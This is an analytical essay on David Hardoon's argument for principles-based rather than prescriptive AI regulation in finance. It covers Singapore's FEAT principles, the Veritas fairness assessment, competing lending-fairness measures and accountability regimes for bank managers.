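# David Hardoon's argument for principles-based rather than prescriptive AI regulation in finance

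## Hardoon, the Singapore regulator and the FEAT principles of 2018

David Hardoon, a data scientist, holds that a financial regulator should state what it wants firms to achieve when they use artificial intelligence (AI), and leave each firm to choose the means, justify the choice and answer for the result. The usual alternative is prescription, where the regulator itself decides, for example, which data a bank may feed into a model or how often the bank must test it. Hardoon helped put a version of the principles-based approach into practice in 2018 as an official of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. He co-chaired the committee behind the FEAT principles, fourteen short statements on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency.

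Financial firms were already using these systems when the principles came out. Leading banks used machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, for marketing, sales, trading, risk and compliance, according to PwC's *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018). Insurers used it to group customers, underwrite policies and manage claims. Such a model can determine whether someone gets a loan and at what price.

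Hardoon has a doctorate in machine learning and co-founded a company, Azendian Solutions, before joining MAS. The regulator made him its first chief data officer and head of a new Data Analytics Group, which started on 15 March 2017, as The Asian Banker's *MAS sets up data analytics group* reported. According to the biography in IAPP's *David Hardoon*, he reported to the deputy managing director for financial supervision as chief data officer and later, as special advisor on AI, to the deputy managing director for markets and development. MAS both polices and promotes Singapore's financial sector, and Hardoon worked in both areas.

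Hardoon then moved to the private sector, joining UnionBank of the Philippines as senior adviser for data and AI in May 2020, according to Inquirer Business' *UnionBank appoints world-leading Data Scientist to further advance digital capabilities* (2020). By September 2022 he was the bank's chief data and AI officer, as well as chief data and innovation officer of the Aboitiz group, a Philippine conglomerate, and managing director of the group's data company, according to Manila Bulletin's *UnionBank on keeping banking relevant with data science and artificial intelligence* (2022). On 7 April 2025 Standard Chartered (2025) named him global head of AI enablement, responsible for building the bank's AI capabilities and governance. He has since left the bank, and in June 2026 he took charge of advanced AI for Southeast Asia at the consultancy Accenture, as People Matters' *Accenture appoints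 Dr David R Hardoon as Managing Director* reported. Since 2020, therefore, Hardoon has made his argument while working for firms that gain more freedom under the approach he recommends. This matters where his own recollection is the only evidence for a point, though it is no objection to the argument itself.

### Two distinctions

How much detail a requirement contains is a separate matter from whether a firm faces a penalty for ignoring it. People who argue about "principles versus rules" often run the two together, as if a principle were by nature optional and a rule by nature enforceable. All four combinations are possible. Lending supplies an example of each:

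| | Detailed rule | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | A bank may lend a home buyer no more than 80% of the property's value. | The law obliges lenders to treat applicants fairly, on pain of a fine, and leaves the method to them. |
| **Not binding** | A guideline recommends that lenders re-test their credit models every six months. | A lender should be able to justify using an applicant's gender in a credit model. |

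The 80% limit was a real rule as of 2010, when MAS gave it as an example of its rules on housing loans. The unenforced principle at the bottom right is one of the FEAT principles applied to a loan. The other two examples are hypothetical.

Regulators also mix the forms within a single subject. MAS did so in June 2007 for a type of life insurance in which policyholders share in the performance of a fund. It issued a binding notice that set governance requirements and minimum standards of disclosure, but agreed with the insurers that it need not prescribe the details of disclosure. The industry association then wrote guidelines on those details.

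Hardoon's argument is mainly about how detailed regulation should be, and he says little about penalties. A regulator could accept all of it and still fine a firm that failed to meet the stated objective. The FEAT principles are an awkward test of the argument because they are both worded generally and free of legal sanction. Whether they succeeded or failed, the reason might be the room they left for judgement or the lack of penalties.

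### What binds a bank in Singapore

The fullest account of how the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) chooses between these forms is its *Tenets of Effective Regulation* (2010), published seven years before Hardoon arrived. MAS explains there that Parliament passes the main Acts and delegates to it the power to issue regulations, directions and notices under them. These "have the effect of law and breaches carry enforceable sanctions and penalties". A notice typically applies to a whole class of firms, such as banks or life insurers, but MAS can also direct a single institution.

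MAS called its guidelines "recommended practice but not legal obligations". A bank that departs from one commits no offence and pays no fine, but MAS may take the departure into account when it assesses how risky the bank is. That matters to a firm that deals with its supervisor year after year, though the consequence is milder and less predictable than a penalty.

MAS favoured clear prescriptive rules where the industry's incentives run against the regulator's objectives. It favoured broad principles where incentives are sufficiently aligned and where practices vary so much between firms, and are so hard to observe from outside, that checking compliance with a detailed rule would be difficult. In such cases, it argued, detailed rules often cannot cover every scenario, and firms will aim only to avoid breaching them. MAS thought a firm's own board and senior management could handle governance,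 internal control and risk management better than any single set of rules.

Part of the case for regulating AI through principles therefore existed before MAS drafted any, because models differ from bank to bank and outsiders cannot easily see what they do. It is much less clear that lenders' and regulators' incentives are aligned. A lender and a well-run regulator both want an accurate credit model, but an accurate model can still treat some group of borrowers badly at no cost to the lender.

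MAS also acknowledged the drawbacks of flexibility. Firms that must interpret a principle cannot be sure when they have breached it, and MAS reported hearing "frequently" from institutions that they would rather have clarity. They worried about legal risk and about competitors who might read the same words more generously. In the monograph, published two years after the 2008 financial crisis, MAS observed that some countries had relied too much on financial institutions to manage their own risks. MAS wanted to keep both principles and prescriptive rules and choose between them case by case, not to regulate lightly. This is a more cautious position than Hardoon's.

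### Two lunches and a committee

Hardoon described how FEAT began in Analyse Asia's *Enabling AI at Scale*, a podcast interview released on 22 July 2025, while he was at Standard Chartered. (The transcript has "FAIR" where he means FEAT.) Part of his job at MAS was to help the industry adopt AI. Everyone he spoke to claimed to be adopting it already. When he looked closer, it was often unclear whether the systems were in production or whether anybody used them.

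So Hardoon took the compliance officers of the local banks to lunch. He recalled that they were "very shaken" and wondered why MAS was feeding them. He then had lunch separately with chief information officers, chief data officers and heads of AI, and asked them the same question: what is stopping you? The technologists blamed compliance, while the compliance officers cited their own understanding of what the regulator intended. Hardoon thought both groups meant well but that "no one was properly clapping". He concluded that the industry lacked a public statement of what MAS expected.

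On this account, the obstacle was largely a wrong guess about the rules, which a regulator can correct by saying what it wants, without adding any new prohibition. But the account is one participant's memory of events seven years earlier, and it includes no count of banks, no named rule that anyone had misread and no project that a misreading had stopped. It also puts somewhat more emphasis on innovation than MAS did at the time. When MAS announced the work on 2 April 2018, in a release reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore And Financial Industry To Develop Guidance* (2018), it spoke of strengthening firms' internal governance and reducing the risk that they would misuse data. Hardoon's own statement in that release covers both encouraging innovative uses and putting in place "the right conditions for their ethical use".

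Hardoon admits to "the frustration of some at the beginning" with the principles MAS published, because "we didn't say how". MAS had recorded the same complaint in 2010. The diagnosis from the lunches was that people did not know what the regulator allowed, yet the document still left many particular cases open.

Hardoon answers with a comparison to a speed limit. A driver who knows that the limit is 50 kilometres an hour can drive at 50, without arguing for 70 or slowing to 30. The comparison supports his case only if the firm sets the limit, because a speed limit is itself a highly prescriptive rule. In the passage from Analyse Asia, MAS supplies the objective, people inside the bank debate what it means for them, and the staff who build the systems then receive a definite limit from their employer. Hardoon does not put it this way, but the implication is that principles-based regulation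 moves the work of writing detailed rules from the regulator to the firm, so two banks may set different limits for the same situation.

The drafting committee had ten members. Hardoon co-chaired it with Hsieh Fu Hua, a former chairman of the bank UOB. V K Rajah, a senior counsel, and Teo Swee Lian, an independent company director, were advisers. The other six worked for financial firms, most of them as heads of data or analytics. Their employers were DBS, OCBC and UOB (Singapore's three big local banks), the insurer Allianz, the Singapore Exchange, and Standard Chartered, whose data office Hardoon joined seven years later.

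MAS also took views from financial institutions, industry associations, financial technology firms, technology providers and academics, according to its release in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles* (2018). Neither the committee nor that list of contributors includes a consumer organisation. The people who knew best what a bank could manage contributed heavily to the text, and they worked for the firms that would later interpret it.

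### The fourteen principles

MAS published the principles on 12 November 2018. In *Meet FEAT* (2018), the law firm Cleary Gottlieb said it believed they were the first of their kind from any central bank or financial regulator. The principles apply to "artificial intelligence and data analytics" (AIDA), a term broad enough to include conventional statistical scoring as well as machine learning.

Four of the fourteen principles concern fairness, including a firm's need to justify its use of personal attributes such as gender or age. Five concern accountability, from approval inside the firm to a customer's means of appeal. Under the two ethics principles, a firm's use of AIDA should match its own ethical standards, values and codes of conduct, and decisions that rest on AIDA should meet at least the standards that apply to human decisions. MAS thus relied on each firm's existing code instead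 of writing a code of ethics for machines. PwC called this pragmatic, given that no globally recognised framework for AI ethics existed. However, the ethics principles are only as demanding as the firm's existing standards, so a lender whose loan officers treat customers carelessly could meet both with a model that treats them no better.

The three transparency principles are closer to specific instructions. Firms should disclose in their general communications that they use AIDA. If a customer asks, they should explain clearly what data went into a decision, how the data affected it, and what consequences the decision may have for that customer. A bank that turns down a loan application should be able to tell the applicant, for instance, that a short repayment history counted against the application, and what the refusal will mean. The principles set no deadline, format or level of detail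 for the reply. PwC took them to require a plain-language explanation of a model's inputs and possible outputs, but not disclosure of the firm's intellectual property.

Although the principles were worded in general terms, PwC warned that fully implementing those on explanation would require significant changes to customer-facing systems, and perhaps to the models themselves. Following even one sentence of the principles strictly might require a bank to give up a model it could not explain.

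How much a firm should do depends on materiality, which means roughly how serious the consequences of a decision could be. MAS wanted firms to set their internal requirements accordingly, so that a model for refusing mortgages would get closer attention than one for choosing which credit card to advertise. Here again, the firm makes the judgement and builds it into its own procedures.

MAS described the principles as guidance, and they are not among the regulations, directions and notices whose breach carries a penalty. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body that later helped to develop methods for applying them, says in *Monetary Authority of Singapore* that they set out "aspirational" properties of an AI system. PwC told its clients that the principles were "not intended to be prescriptive", but advised them to treat the text as a rough blueprint for regulation that might be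 a few years away. MAS set out more detailed expectations in its 2026 guidelines.

In the meantime, firms had to fill the gaps in the principles themselves. The largest gap was in the principles on fairness, which depend on whether a firm can justify what it does. PwC pointed out that these principles do not define "justified" or give criteria for telling a good justification from a bad one. Each firm would have to write its own definition and criteria.

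## Fairness as a question of context, from 2019 onward

Hardoon thinks that what counts as fair depends on who is deciding, where and for what purpose, so a regulator cannot settle it in advance for every firm. He therefore does not see the missing definition of "justified" as an oversight. He made an early version of this argument in a panel discussion described in SGInnovate's *Is It Possible for AI to Be Ethical?* (2019). His evidence was the Moral Machine, an online survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about whom a driverless car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Hardoon said that the survey went out to 40 million people, and that people from Asian cultures chose to hit the younger person while Americans chose to hit the older one. He concluded that ethics "is not universal, but culturally situated and contextual".

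The study, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018, supports a weaker claim than Hardoon's. He described a reversal, but the study found a difference of degree, with respondents in its eastern group of countries showing a much weaker preference for sparing the young than respondents elsewhere. The study also counted about 40 million decisions, not 40 million people.

Even the accurate version gives his case only limited support. It shows that people disagree, but some of them may be wrong. The disagreement is also between countries, which might give Singapore a reason to write different rules from America's but gives two banks in Singapore no reason to apply different standards to the same applicant.

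Hardoon came closer to supplying that reason in a 2025 interview with Analyse Asia. He wanted every firm to share the objective of causing no harm, but said that how a firm pursues it is "up to you because it depends". He described Chinese, American and European regulation as different ways of pursuing the same goal. This position is more useful to a regulator, which can hold everyone to a common goal. It is weaker when the choice of method determines who is harmed, as it sometimes does in lending.

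### Four principles and no list of forbidden data

The wording of the fairness principles appears in an annex to FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from an international programme on access to finance. MAS grouped two of them under "Justifiability" and two under "Accuracy and Bias". In substance:

- AIDA-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups, unless the firm can justify those decisions.
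- The firm should be able to justify using personal attributes as inputs to such decisions.
- The firm should regularly review and validate its data and models for accuracy and relevance, and to minimise unintentional bias.
- The firm should regularly review the decisions themselves, so that models behave as it designed and intended.

A bank needs both the principle on disadvantage, which concerns results, and the one on personal attributes, which concerns inputs. A credit model that does not use an applicant's gender may still refuse women more often, and a model that does use it may leave neither sex worse off. The review for bias covers only unintentional bias. A bank that deliberately treats two groups differently has to defend that under the justifiability principles. Yeong Zee Kin, a Singapore data-protection official who sat on the same 2019 panel, similarly said that a company that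 discriminates intentionally must be prepared to defend itself to regulators, and that unintentional discrimination is the harder problem.

Regulators usually either ban or permit the use of personal attributes, but MAS did neither. "We didn't say you can or you can't," Hardoon told Analyse Asia. He explained that a firm must have an intention behind the use, and that the reason must be right and fit the organisation's objectives. The condition about objectives is Hardoon's interpretation and does not appear in the fairness principles. A lender's objectives could include profiting from a group with few other places to borrow.

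Hardoon gives two reasons for leaving the question open. The first is that a firm needs to know people's gender to check for gender discrimination. Even when gender is removed from the data, a sophisticated model can infer it from a combination of occupation, spending patterns and gaps in employment, which all differ on average between men and women. A bank that holds no gender data cannot easily detect this.

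Hardoon is right that detecting gender bias requires data on gender, but this supports less than he concludes from it. A prescriptive rule could forbid lenders to use gender as a model input and still require them to use it when testing the model's decisions. The need to detect bias is therefore an argument only against rules that ban lenders from holding the data.

His other reason comes from a conversation with two unnamed organisations about AI in human resources. One had reviewed the technology and rejected it because it did not suit the organisation's approach to conduct. The other knew the risk of discrimination but went ahead because its programme was designated for women, so the comparison with men did not arise. Hardoon accepts both decisions, since each organisation had thought about its intent. A single rule on AI in hiring would have overruled one of them for no obvious gain.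 Still, consistency with an organisation's own aims is a weak test, because a system that selects among women can favour younger women over older ones, and the programme's purpose would not excuse that.

### The Apple Card

Hardoon uses the Apple Card, a credit card that Goldman Sachs issued with Apple, to illustrate the problem with excluding gender information. In 2019, customers alleged on social media that the card gave women lower credit limits. According to Hardoon, the companies replied that regulation did not allow them to use gender information, but that did not guarantee that gender had no effect.

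New York's Department of Financial Services examined underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York residents and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, in either treatment or effect, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). Women and men with similar credit characteristics had similar outcomes, the law firm Goodwin reported in *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021). The department did find problems with customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, according to Banking Dive. The companies had made approved customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms, and they changed that policy.

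Hardoon does not mention this outcome. The case is a fair example of his narrower point about testing, but not of a model that discriminated in secret. Investigators could compare men with women only because they knew or could estimate each applicant's sex. The comparison was also limited, because if women have shorter credit histories on average, a lender can give women as a group lower credit limits while treating each woman exactly like a man with the same history. The department was aware of this problem, and Goodwin quotes its warning that the data creditors use "can perpetuate unintended biased outcomes".

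Hardoon's version of the law is roughly right. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars American lenders from discriminating by sex, race, age and several other attributes. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally stopped lenders at the time from asking card applicants their sex. It made an exception for lenders testing their own compliance, so the law already separated testing from lending decisions.

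American law also contained something close to the FEAT principle on disadvantage. Under the "effects test", which Regulation B had included since 1977, a lender could be liable for a practice with discriminatory effects, even unintended ones, unless the practice had a legitimate business justification (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Both standards tolerate an unequal result if there is a good enough reason for it, but an American court could reject the reason and hold the lender liable. The test was a binding principle, and lenders worked under it for almost fifty years without the regulation prescribing one formula for fairness.

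When New York closed its inquiry, its superintendent, Linda Lacewell, called for lending discrimination law to be strengthened and modernised, according to Finextra's *Probe into Apple Card finds no evidence of gender discrimination*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since weakened federal regulation. Its rule of 22 April 2026 eliminated the effects test from 21 July, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reported. The ban on discriminating by sex remains, and states including California and Massachusetts keep their own strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. On 29 October the civil rights group National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the change, represented by Rouzer's organisation, the National Consumer Law Center. Theirs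 was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. For now, MAS expects banks in Singapore to justify a kind of unequal result that US federal regulation no longer requires American banks to justify.

### Two measures of fairness in one loan book

Suppose a regulator did want to prescribe what fair lending means. It would need a measure, and the plausible measures conflict.

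In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants. In group A 800 would repay, and in group B 500 would. A lender who could tell exactly who would repay, and approved only those people, would approve 80% of A and 50% of B.

One measure of fairness, demographic parity, compares the share of all applicants that the lender approves in each group. This lender is unfair by that measure because it approves 80% of one group and 50% of the other. Another measure, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among people who would repay. The lender approves all of them in both groups, so it is fair by this measure.

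If the lender instead approves 65% of each group, the total stays at 1,300 loans. Group A has 800 people who would repay but gets only 650 loans, so 150 of them go without. In group B, the lender approves all 500 people who would repay and another 150 who will default.

| Lender's policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | A's repayers approved | B's repayers approved | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
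| Approve exactly the repayers | 80% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Approve 65% of each group | 65% | 65% | 81% | 100% | 150 |
| Approve 80% of each group | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 300 |

The last row shows that a lender can satisfy both measures at once, but only by lending to 300 people in B who will default. Those defaults cost the lender money and damage the borrowers' credit records.

If group B repays less often because employers and banks shut its members out in the past, lending strictly by expected repayment continues that exclusion, and a regulator might accept some defaults to end it. But the 150 people in A who lose their loans did nothing to cause the exclusion, and a loan may not benefit someone who cannot repay it. No one can choose between these arguments by arithmetic alone, so whoever prescribes one measure is deciding who is worse off.

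In practice, lenders see repayment only among the people they approved, so they can measure equal opportunity only by estimating whether the people they refused would have repaid. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) used seven real data sets to compare methods for making credit models fairer. It scored each method on several fairness criteria and on profitability, so that managers and policymakers could see how much profit a given level of fairness costs. Once someone has chosen a fairness criterion, checking whether a model meets it is a more ordinary statistical task. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) sets out a formal test that assumes a model is fair and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. It also provides a way to find which factors produce an unfair result.

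All this supports Hardoon against the view that a regulator could simply look up the correct definition of fairness, but it doesn't establish that the bank should choose one. Legislatures often decide who bears a burden, and unlike a bank's managers, they answer to the people in both groups. To argue that this policy choice should be left to the firm, Hardoon also needs to claim that the right measure varies too much from one use to another for a general rule to cover.

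### How Veritas turned the principles into a test

The people who built the assessment method for the FEAT principles made that claim explicitly. MAS convened the Veritas consortium, a group of more than 25 banks, insurers and AI firms, to work out how to apply the principles. Hardoon led the initiative while at MAS, according to the Singapore FinTech Festival profile *Dr David Hardoon*. KrASIA's *Singapore’s MAS is developing fairness metrics for responsible AI adoptions* reported that Sopnendu Mohanty, MAS's chief fintech officer, described the aim as a "mathematical way to validate" AI systems against the principles.

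The method that came out of it requires the people responsible for a system to "stake a claim" by saying what fairness means for that system and how they will measure it, preferably while they are still designing it. Lachlan McCalman of the Gradient Institute gives the reason in *Assessing AI fairness in finance* (2021), where he argues that no assessment covering many kinds of system can impose one measure of fairness on all of them. His example is hiring, where some people think gender quotas are fair and others think fairness means hiding the applicant's gender. Both views have reasoned defenders, and anyone who uses a mathematical measure of fairness commits to a view of this kind.

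A bank first matches its scrutiny to the stakes, as MAS had asked in 2018, and also to how complex and autonomous the system is. A model that only informs internal research might be exempt. For a system that needs the full treatment, slides from a webinar at Télécom Paris (2021) divide the work into five parts. Applied to the lender with groups A and B, they run as follows:

1. **Objectives and context.** The bank lists the people its model affects and the harms and benefits to them, such as a wrongly refused loan or a debt that the borrower cannot repay. From these it derives its fairness objectives. It might choose equal opportunity, on the ground that refusing a good borrower is the worst error.
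2. **Data and models.** The bank looks for unintentional bias, for instance in thinner records for group B.
3. **Disadvantage.** It calculates its chosen measure for both groups and compares the result with its objective.
4. **Personal attributes.** It justifies each one that the model uses.
5. **Monitoring.** It shows how it will keep reviewing the system in use.

The bank does this work by answering eighteen questions. It gives its answers and the evidence to an independent assessor, who judges how far the system aligns with the fairness principles.

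The first phase, which MAS declared complete in January 2021, covered credit scoring and customer marketing, according to Mondo Visione's *Veritas Initiative Addresses Implementation Challenges In The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In one published study, McCalman's team tested an invented system for marketing personal loans. They reasoned that if the system leads someone to take a loan they would not otherwise have taken, it bears some responsibility for what follows. So they measured how much it raised the default rate above that of customers who sought loans unprompted, both overall and among groups at particular risk. A bank that checked only whether men and women saw the advertisement equally often would have missed this harm.

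The consortium also applied the method to live systems in two large banks, according to Gradient Institute's *Using harms and benefits to ground practical AI fairness assessments in finance*. But the published studies used synthetic or open data, because a real assessment would reveal a bank's priorities and its customers' profiles. The trials are therefore good evidence that a bank can carry out the method, but they provide almost no evidence about whether Singapore's banks were lending fairly or changed a model as a result.

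They also exposed practical and conceptual difficulties. McCalman says that fully assessing the hundreds of small models in a bank may be an impossible workload. Most standard measures treat every harm as equal, although a cancelled credit card hurts a customer who is short of money far more than a rich one. Nobody has worked out how to weigh a wrongly refused loan against the benefit of a loan received. In February 2022 the consortium added methods for the other FEAT principles, a checklist, and open-source software for the fairness assessment, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore-Led Industry Consortium Publishes Assessment Methodologies* (2022). A bank using the software must still decide which fairness measure to adopt.

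### A standard the firm writes for itself

Critics can fairly object that this makes the bank the first to judge its own fairness. The principles set no standard for "justified", and the bank picks the measure, so it will be tempted to pick one that its existing model already passes. The lender in the example could adopt equal opportunity and report a perfect score without mentioning that it approves 80% of one group and 50% of the other. A rival could adopt demographic parity and also report a perfect score. Both could satisfy an assessor who checks each bank against its own objective, even though an applicant in group A who would repay gets a loan at one bank and perhaps not at the other.

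McCalman replies that the method separates what is fair in this situation from whether the system does what its owners said it would, two questions that people usually treat as one. An expert can answer the second from the evidence. The first stays open to argument, but the bank has now put its answer in writing, so customers, ethics panels, regulators and the public can challenge it. Without such a statement, a critic has to guess what the bank was trying to do. A prescribed measure would not end the dispute either, since it would fix one contestable answer for every product.

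This is a good reply if outsiders can read the claim. In 2021 the assessments were voluntary, and McCalman could only hope that institutions would publish some or all of them. Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS's proposed guidelines of 2025 included fairness among the controls it expected. A supervisor can examine a bank's unpublished assessments, but a rejected applicant cannot. MAS could remedy this within Hardoon's approach by letting each bank choose its measure of fairness but requiring all of them to publish approval and default rates by group. The lender in the example would keep its policy, but it would have to explain the gap between 80% and 50% to the disadvantaged group.

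## Responsibility with the firm and its board, 2025 and 2026

If each bank chooses its own measure of fairness, it matters who inside the bank makes the choice and what happens to them if it turns out badly. Hardoon addressed part of this issue in interviews while at Standard Chartered, where he had a professional interest in showing that adopting AI and governing it go together.

Hardoon's argument, pieced together from the interviews, has six steps. The quoted words are his, but the order of the steps and the links between them are a reconstruction.

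1. Clear expectations speed up adoption. Firms need governance "in order to accelerate our adoption and usage of technology", Hardoon told Analyse Asia, because people who don't know where the limits are keep stopping.
2. New technology leaves the objective as it was. A bank worried about a chatbot that states falsehoods should first ask what it does when an intern gets something wrong. In Frontier Enterprise's *AI governance and risk, from Standard Chartered’s AI lead*, he described the idea that responsible AI is something new as "legacy thinking".
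3. A firm should therefore extend the controls it already has. Business leaders wrongly suppose that AI requires a whole set of new committees, he told Analyse Asia, and a firm that worked this way would need yet another committee for the next technology.
4. The aim is a level of risk that the firm has chosen, which will not be zero. Banks take large risks when they lend, and they manage by estimating the losses and planning for them. In the Analyse Asia interview he wanted the same discipline in areas such as data security, where he thinks the demand for zero risk makes firms less safe.
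5. Each use of AI needs its own judgement. A bank might switch on an AI assistant for one team, see how it goes, and refuse it to another team for stated reasons. This too comes from Analyse Asia, where he predicted that any single approach to all uses would fail.
6. So the regulator should set the objective, and the firm should decide how to meet it and justify the decision. Hardoon told Frontier Enterprise that regulators and banks find it hard to capture the substance of AI "without over-prescribing methods".

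The second and third steps are mostly management advice, which a bank could follow even under very detailed regulation. Standard Chartered went somewhat beyond the third step. Hardoon told Frontier Enterprise that a dedicated team in the bank's data office oversees all its uses of AI.

The fifth step is hard to carry out with general-purpose tools. About 80,000 Standard Chartered employees use an internal system called SC GPT, according to The Asian Banker's *Standard Chartered’s risk-first approach to scaling AI globally*. Compliance officers used it to write small programs that cut an eight-hour review to one hour. The bank could hardly have assessed that use when it approved the tool, because its staff had not thought of it yet.

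### Choosing how much risk to accept

The fourth step matters most, and one of Hardoon's examples shows what it involves. He told Analyse Asia that 97% of alerts from banks' systems for spotting suspicious transactions are false alarms, and that he had seen AI reduce them by up to half.

Suppose a bank gets 1,000 alerts, of which 970 are false and 30 point to real crime. AI that halves the false alarms leaves 515 alerts to investigate and spares up to 485 customers a blocked payment. If the AI also missed one of the 30 real cases, a drawback Hardoon does not mention, a bank that insisted on zero risk would have to turn the system off, but a bank with a stated risk appetite could accept one missed case, record why, and act if the number rose to five.

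The second bank behaves more sensibly, but most of the harm in this example falls on other people, either customers whose cards stop working or victims of the crime that the bank missed. A bank has a strong reason to estimate the risk of a loan well, because it loses its own money if it gets it wrong, but it has much less reason to estimate carefully how much its mistakes harm other people.

Regulators make banks hold minimum amounts of capital against lending losses, under some of the most detailed rules in finance. If AI risk resembles lending risk, as Hardoon suggests, the comparison supports letting a bank's board choose its risk appetite within limits that regulators set.

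### Testing the speed limit

Hardoon supports the first step with a comparison to a speed limit, which is a good argument for clarity. But the FEAT equivalent of a speed limit would be an instruction to drive at a speed you can justify, and a nervous driver might go slower than necessary. If banks move slowly because they are uncertain, a detailed rule will often help them more than a principle.

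Standard Chartered's own practice supports the same conclusion. AI News' *Inside Standard Chartered’s approach to running AI under privacy rules* (2026) reports that the bank gives its teams pre-approved templates, system designs and data classifications so that they can move faster without bypassing controls. It also turns requirements for data location, retention and access into standard components that projects can reuse. The bank writes these rules itself, as Hardoon's argument implies it should, but some of their content comes from national laws that forbid certain data to leave the country. Clear rules speed up engineers' work equally whether they come from a bank or a parliament.

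In a second version of the comparison, Hardoon describes someone complaining to him that the speed limit was 70 kilometres an hour but their organisation was doing only 40. He replied that an organisation may decide to drive at 40, or hold its heavy trucks to a lower speed and let a small sports car do 70. In other words, a firm can adapt a general limit to its own circumstances.

A rule can leave discretion to the firm if it sets a ceiling. The 80% cap on home loans that MAS once described worked this way, since a cautious bank could stop at 60%. But FEAT contains no such ceiling. The second version of the argument therefore supports a few fixed limits, with discretion inside them, better than it supports principles alone.

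Hardoon could answer that speed is a special case because it has a single scale, on which slower is generally safer. Fairness in lending has no such scale because its measures conflict, so nobody can say which policy is the most cautious. This favours leaving the choice of fairness measure to a reasoned judgement. But some other risks do have a single scale. For example, a regulator could cap the amount of money an AI agent may move without a person's approval, and any bank could choose a lower limit.

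Hardoon applies his point about context to governments too. "What China's doing is not right or wrong," he told Analyse Asia, and he said much the same of the United States and Europe. According to The Asian Banker in 2025, the EU's AI Act puts strict rules on high-risk uses such as credit scoring, American supervisors apply their existing guidance on models, while China requires companies to file certain algorithms with the state.

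It would therefore be wrong to call Hardoon an opponent of the EU's law. His complaint to Frontier Enterprise was partly that banks operating in many countries face conflicting rules. His emphasis on context even gives the EU a defence. If the right method depends on circumstances, European legislators may conclude that theirs require detailed rules on credit scoring. The sixth step then looks like advice for regulators in a position like Singapore's, but Hardoon has not said how regulators would know whether they are in that position.

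### Giving reasons and answering for the result

In return for its freedom, the firm must give reasons for its decisions. Hardoon discussed this in September 2025 in "You Can't Outsource Accountability", an episode of Kevin Werbach's podcast *The Road to Accountable AI*. According to the episode's summary, he distinguishes justifiability from both ethics and accountability, and thinks an organisation must justify its use of AI to itself, to regulators and ultimately to the public.

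The summary does not explain the distinction, but a loan model can illustrate it. A bank might treat applicants ethically but be unable to justify its model because no one there can say why it uses the data it does. The bank might also name an executive to take the blame for the model, which would make someone accountable but still not explain the choice of data. Justifiability requires the bank to give its reasons, preferably before anything goes wrong.

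The three audiences will not accept the same reasons. A bank's managers may accept higher profits as a reason for using a model, but a rejected applicant would not. The public is the hardest to satisfy and has the least power to demand an answer.

FEAT has separate principles on accountability, five in all, which PwC set out when MAS published them. Three concern the inside of the firm:

- An appropriate internal authority should approve the use of AIDA in decision-making.
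- The firm is accountable for models it obtains from outside as well as for those it develops.
- The firm should proactively raise the awareness of management and the board about its use of AIDA.

The other two concern the people the decisions affect. These people should have channels to enquire about a decision, appeal against it and ask for a review. The firm should take into account any relevant extra data they supply, once it has verified the data.

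Suppose a bank buys a credit model, and the model rejects a self-employed applicant after misreading her income. The bank is responsible for the model, so it cannot send her to the vendor. She can appeal and send in her tax returns, and the bank should consider them. But MAS did not say who should review the case, how thoroughly, or what would make an appeal succeed. PwC found "very little guidance" on these points in the original text.

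FEAT also requires little of the board. The firm has to keep directors informed, but they have no explicit duty under the principles to understand, approve or stop a model. The "appropriate internal authority" could be a committee several levels below the board. MAS said more about boards in its 2026 guidelines.

Hardoon says less about directors than his argument seems to need. He told Frontier Enterprise that Standard Chartered's board had adopted a code of conduct and ethics, which he treats as the foundation for responsible AI. In the Analyse Asia interview he asked "what is our risk appetite?" without saying who should answer. A bank's board normally sets its risk appetite, which suggests that the fourth step gives directors a central role. Hardoon does not say in either interview what should happen to a director who chooses badly.

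### Making managers answer personally

Four legal academics have proposed consequences for individuals. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021) start from a premise that Hardoon could accept, that outsiders are badly placed to supervise AI. They gave three reasons in an earlier blog post, Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues' *Regulating AI in Finance*: developers know far more about a system than regulators do, a change in the data can change how the system behaves, and AI systems can affect one another unexpectedly. They concluded that regulating AI purely by traditional means was "nigh impossible".

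Their answer is to use the law to strengthen control inside the firm, by making named people responsible for it. Several financial centres had already begun to do this for banking in general, as Buckley and colleagues describe:

| Place | Start | What the regime involved |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2016 | Regulators approve senior managers, who each have a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps when they delegate. |
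| Hong Kong | 2016 | Securities firms name a manager in charge of each core function, including risk, compliance and information technology. |
| Australia | 2018 | Banks give the regulator a map showing who is accountable for what. Those people must take reasonable steps to protect the bank's soundness and reputation. |
| Singapore | 2021 | Senior managers are responsible for their staff and the conduct of their business, but MAS gives no list of mandatory responsibilities. |

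Under such a regime, the manager in charge is responsible for staff, outside contractors and computer systems, including AI. If a manager's credit model harms customers, the defence has to be that the manager exercised due diligence, not that nobody understood the model.

Buckley and colleagues would make this more specific by adding three tools. Before buying or deploying a system, a firm would have to examine the system's characteristics and map the data behind it, looking for bias, gaps and poor quality. Someone would have to be able to explain the system's functions, limits and risks for as long as it runs. Independent committees with a mix of expertise would review some systems. One such committee persuaded Axon, which makes police body cameras, to suspend facial recognition in its cameras, but others have had less impact.

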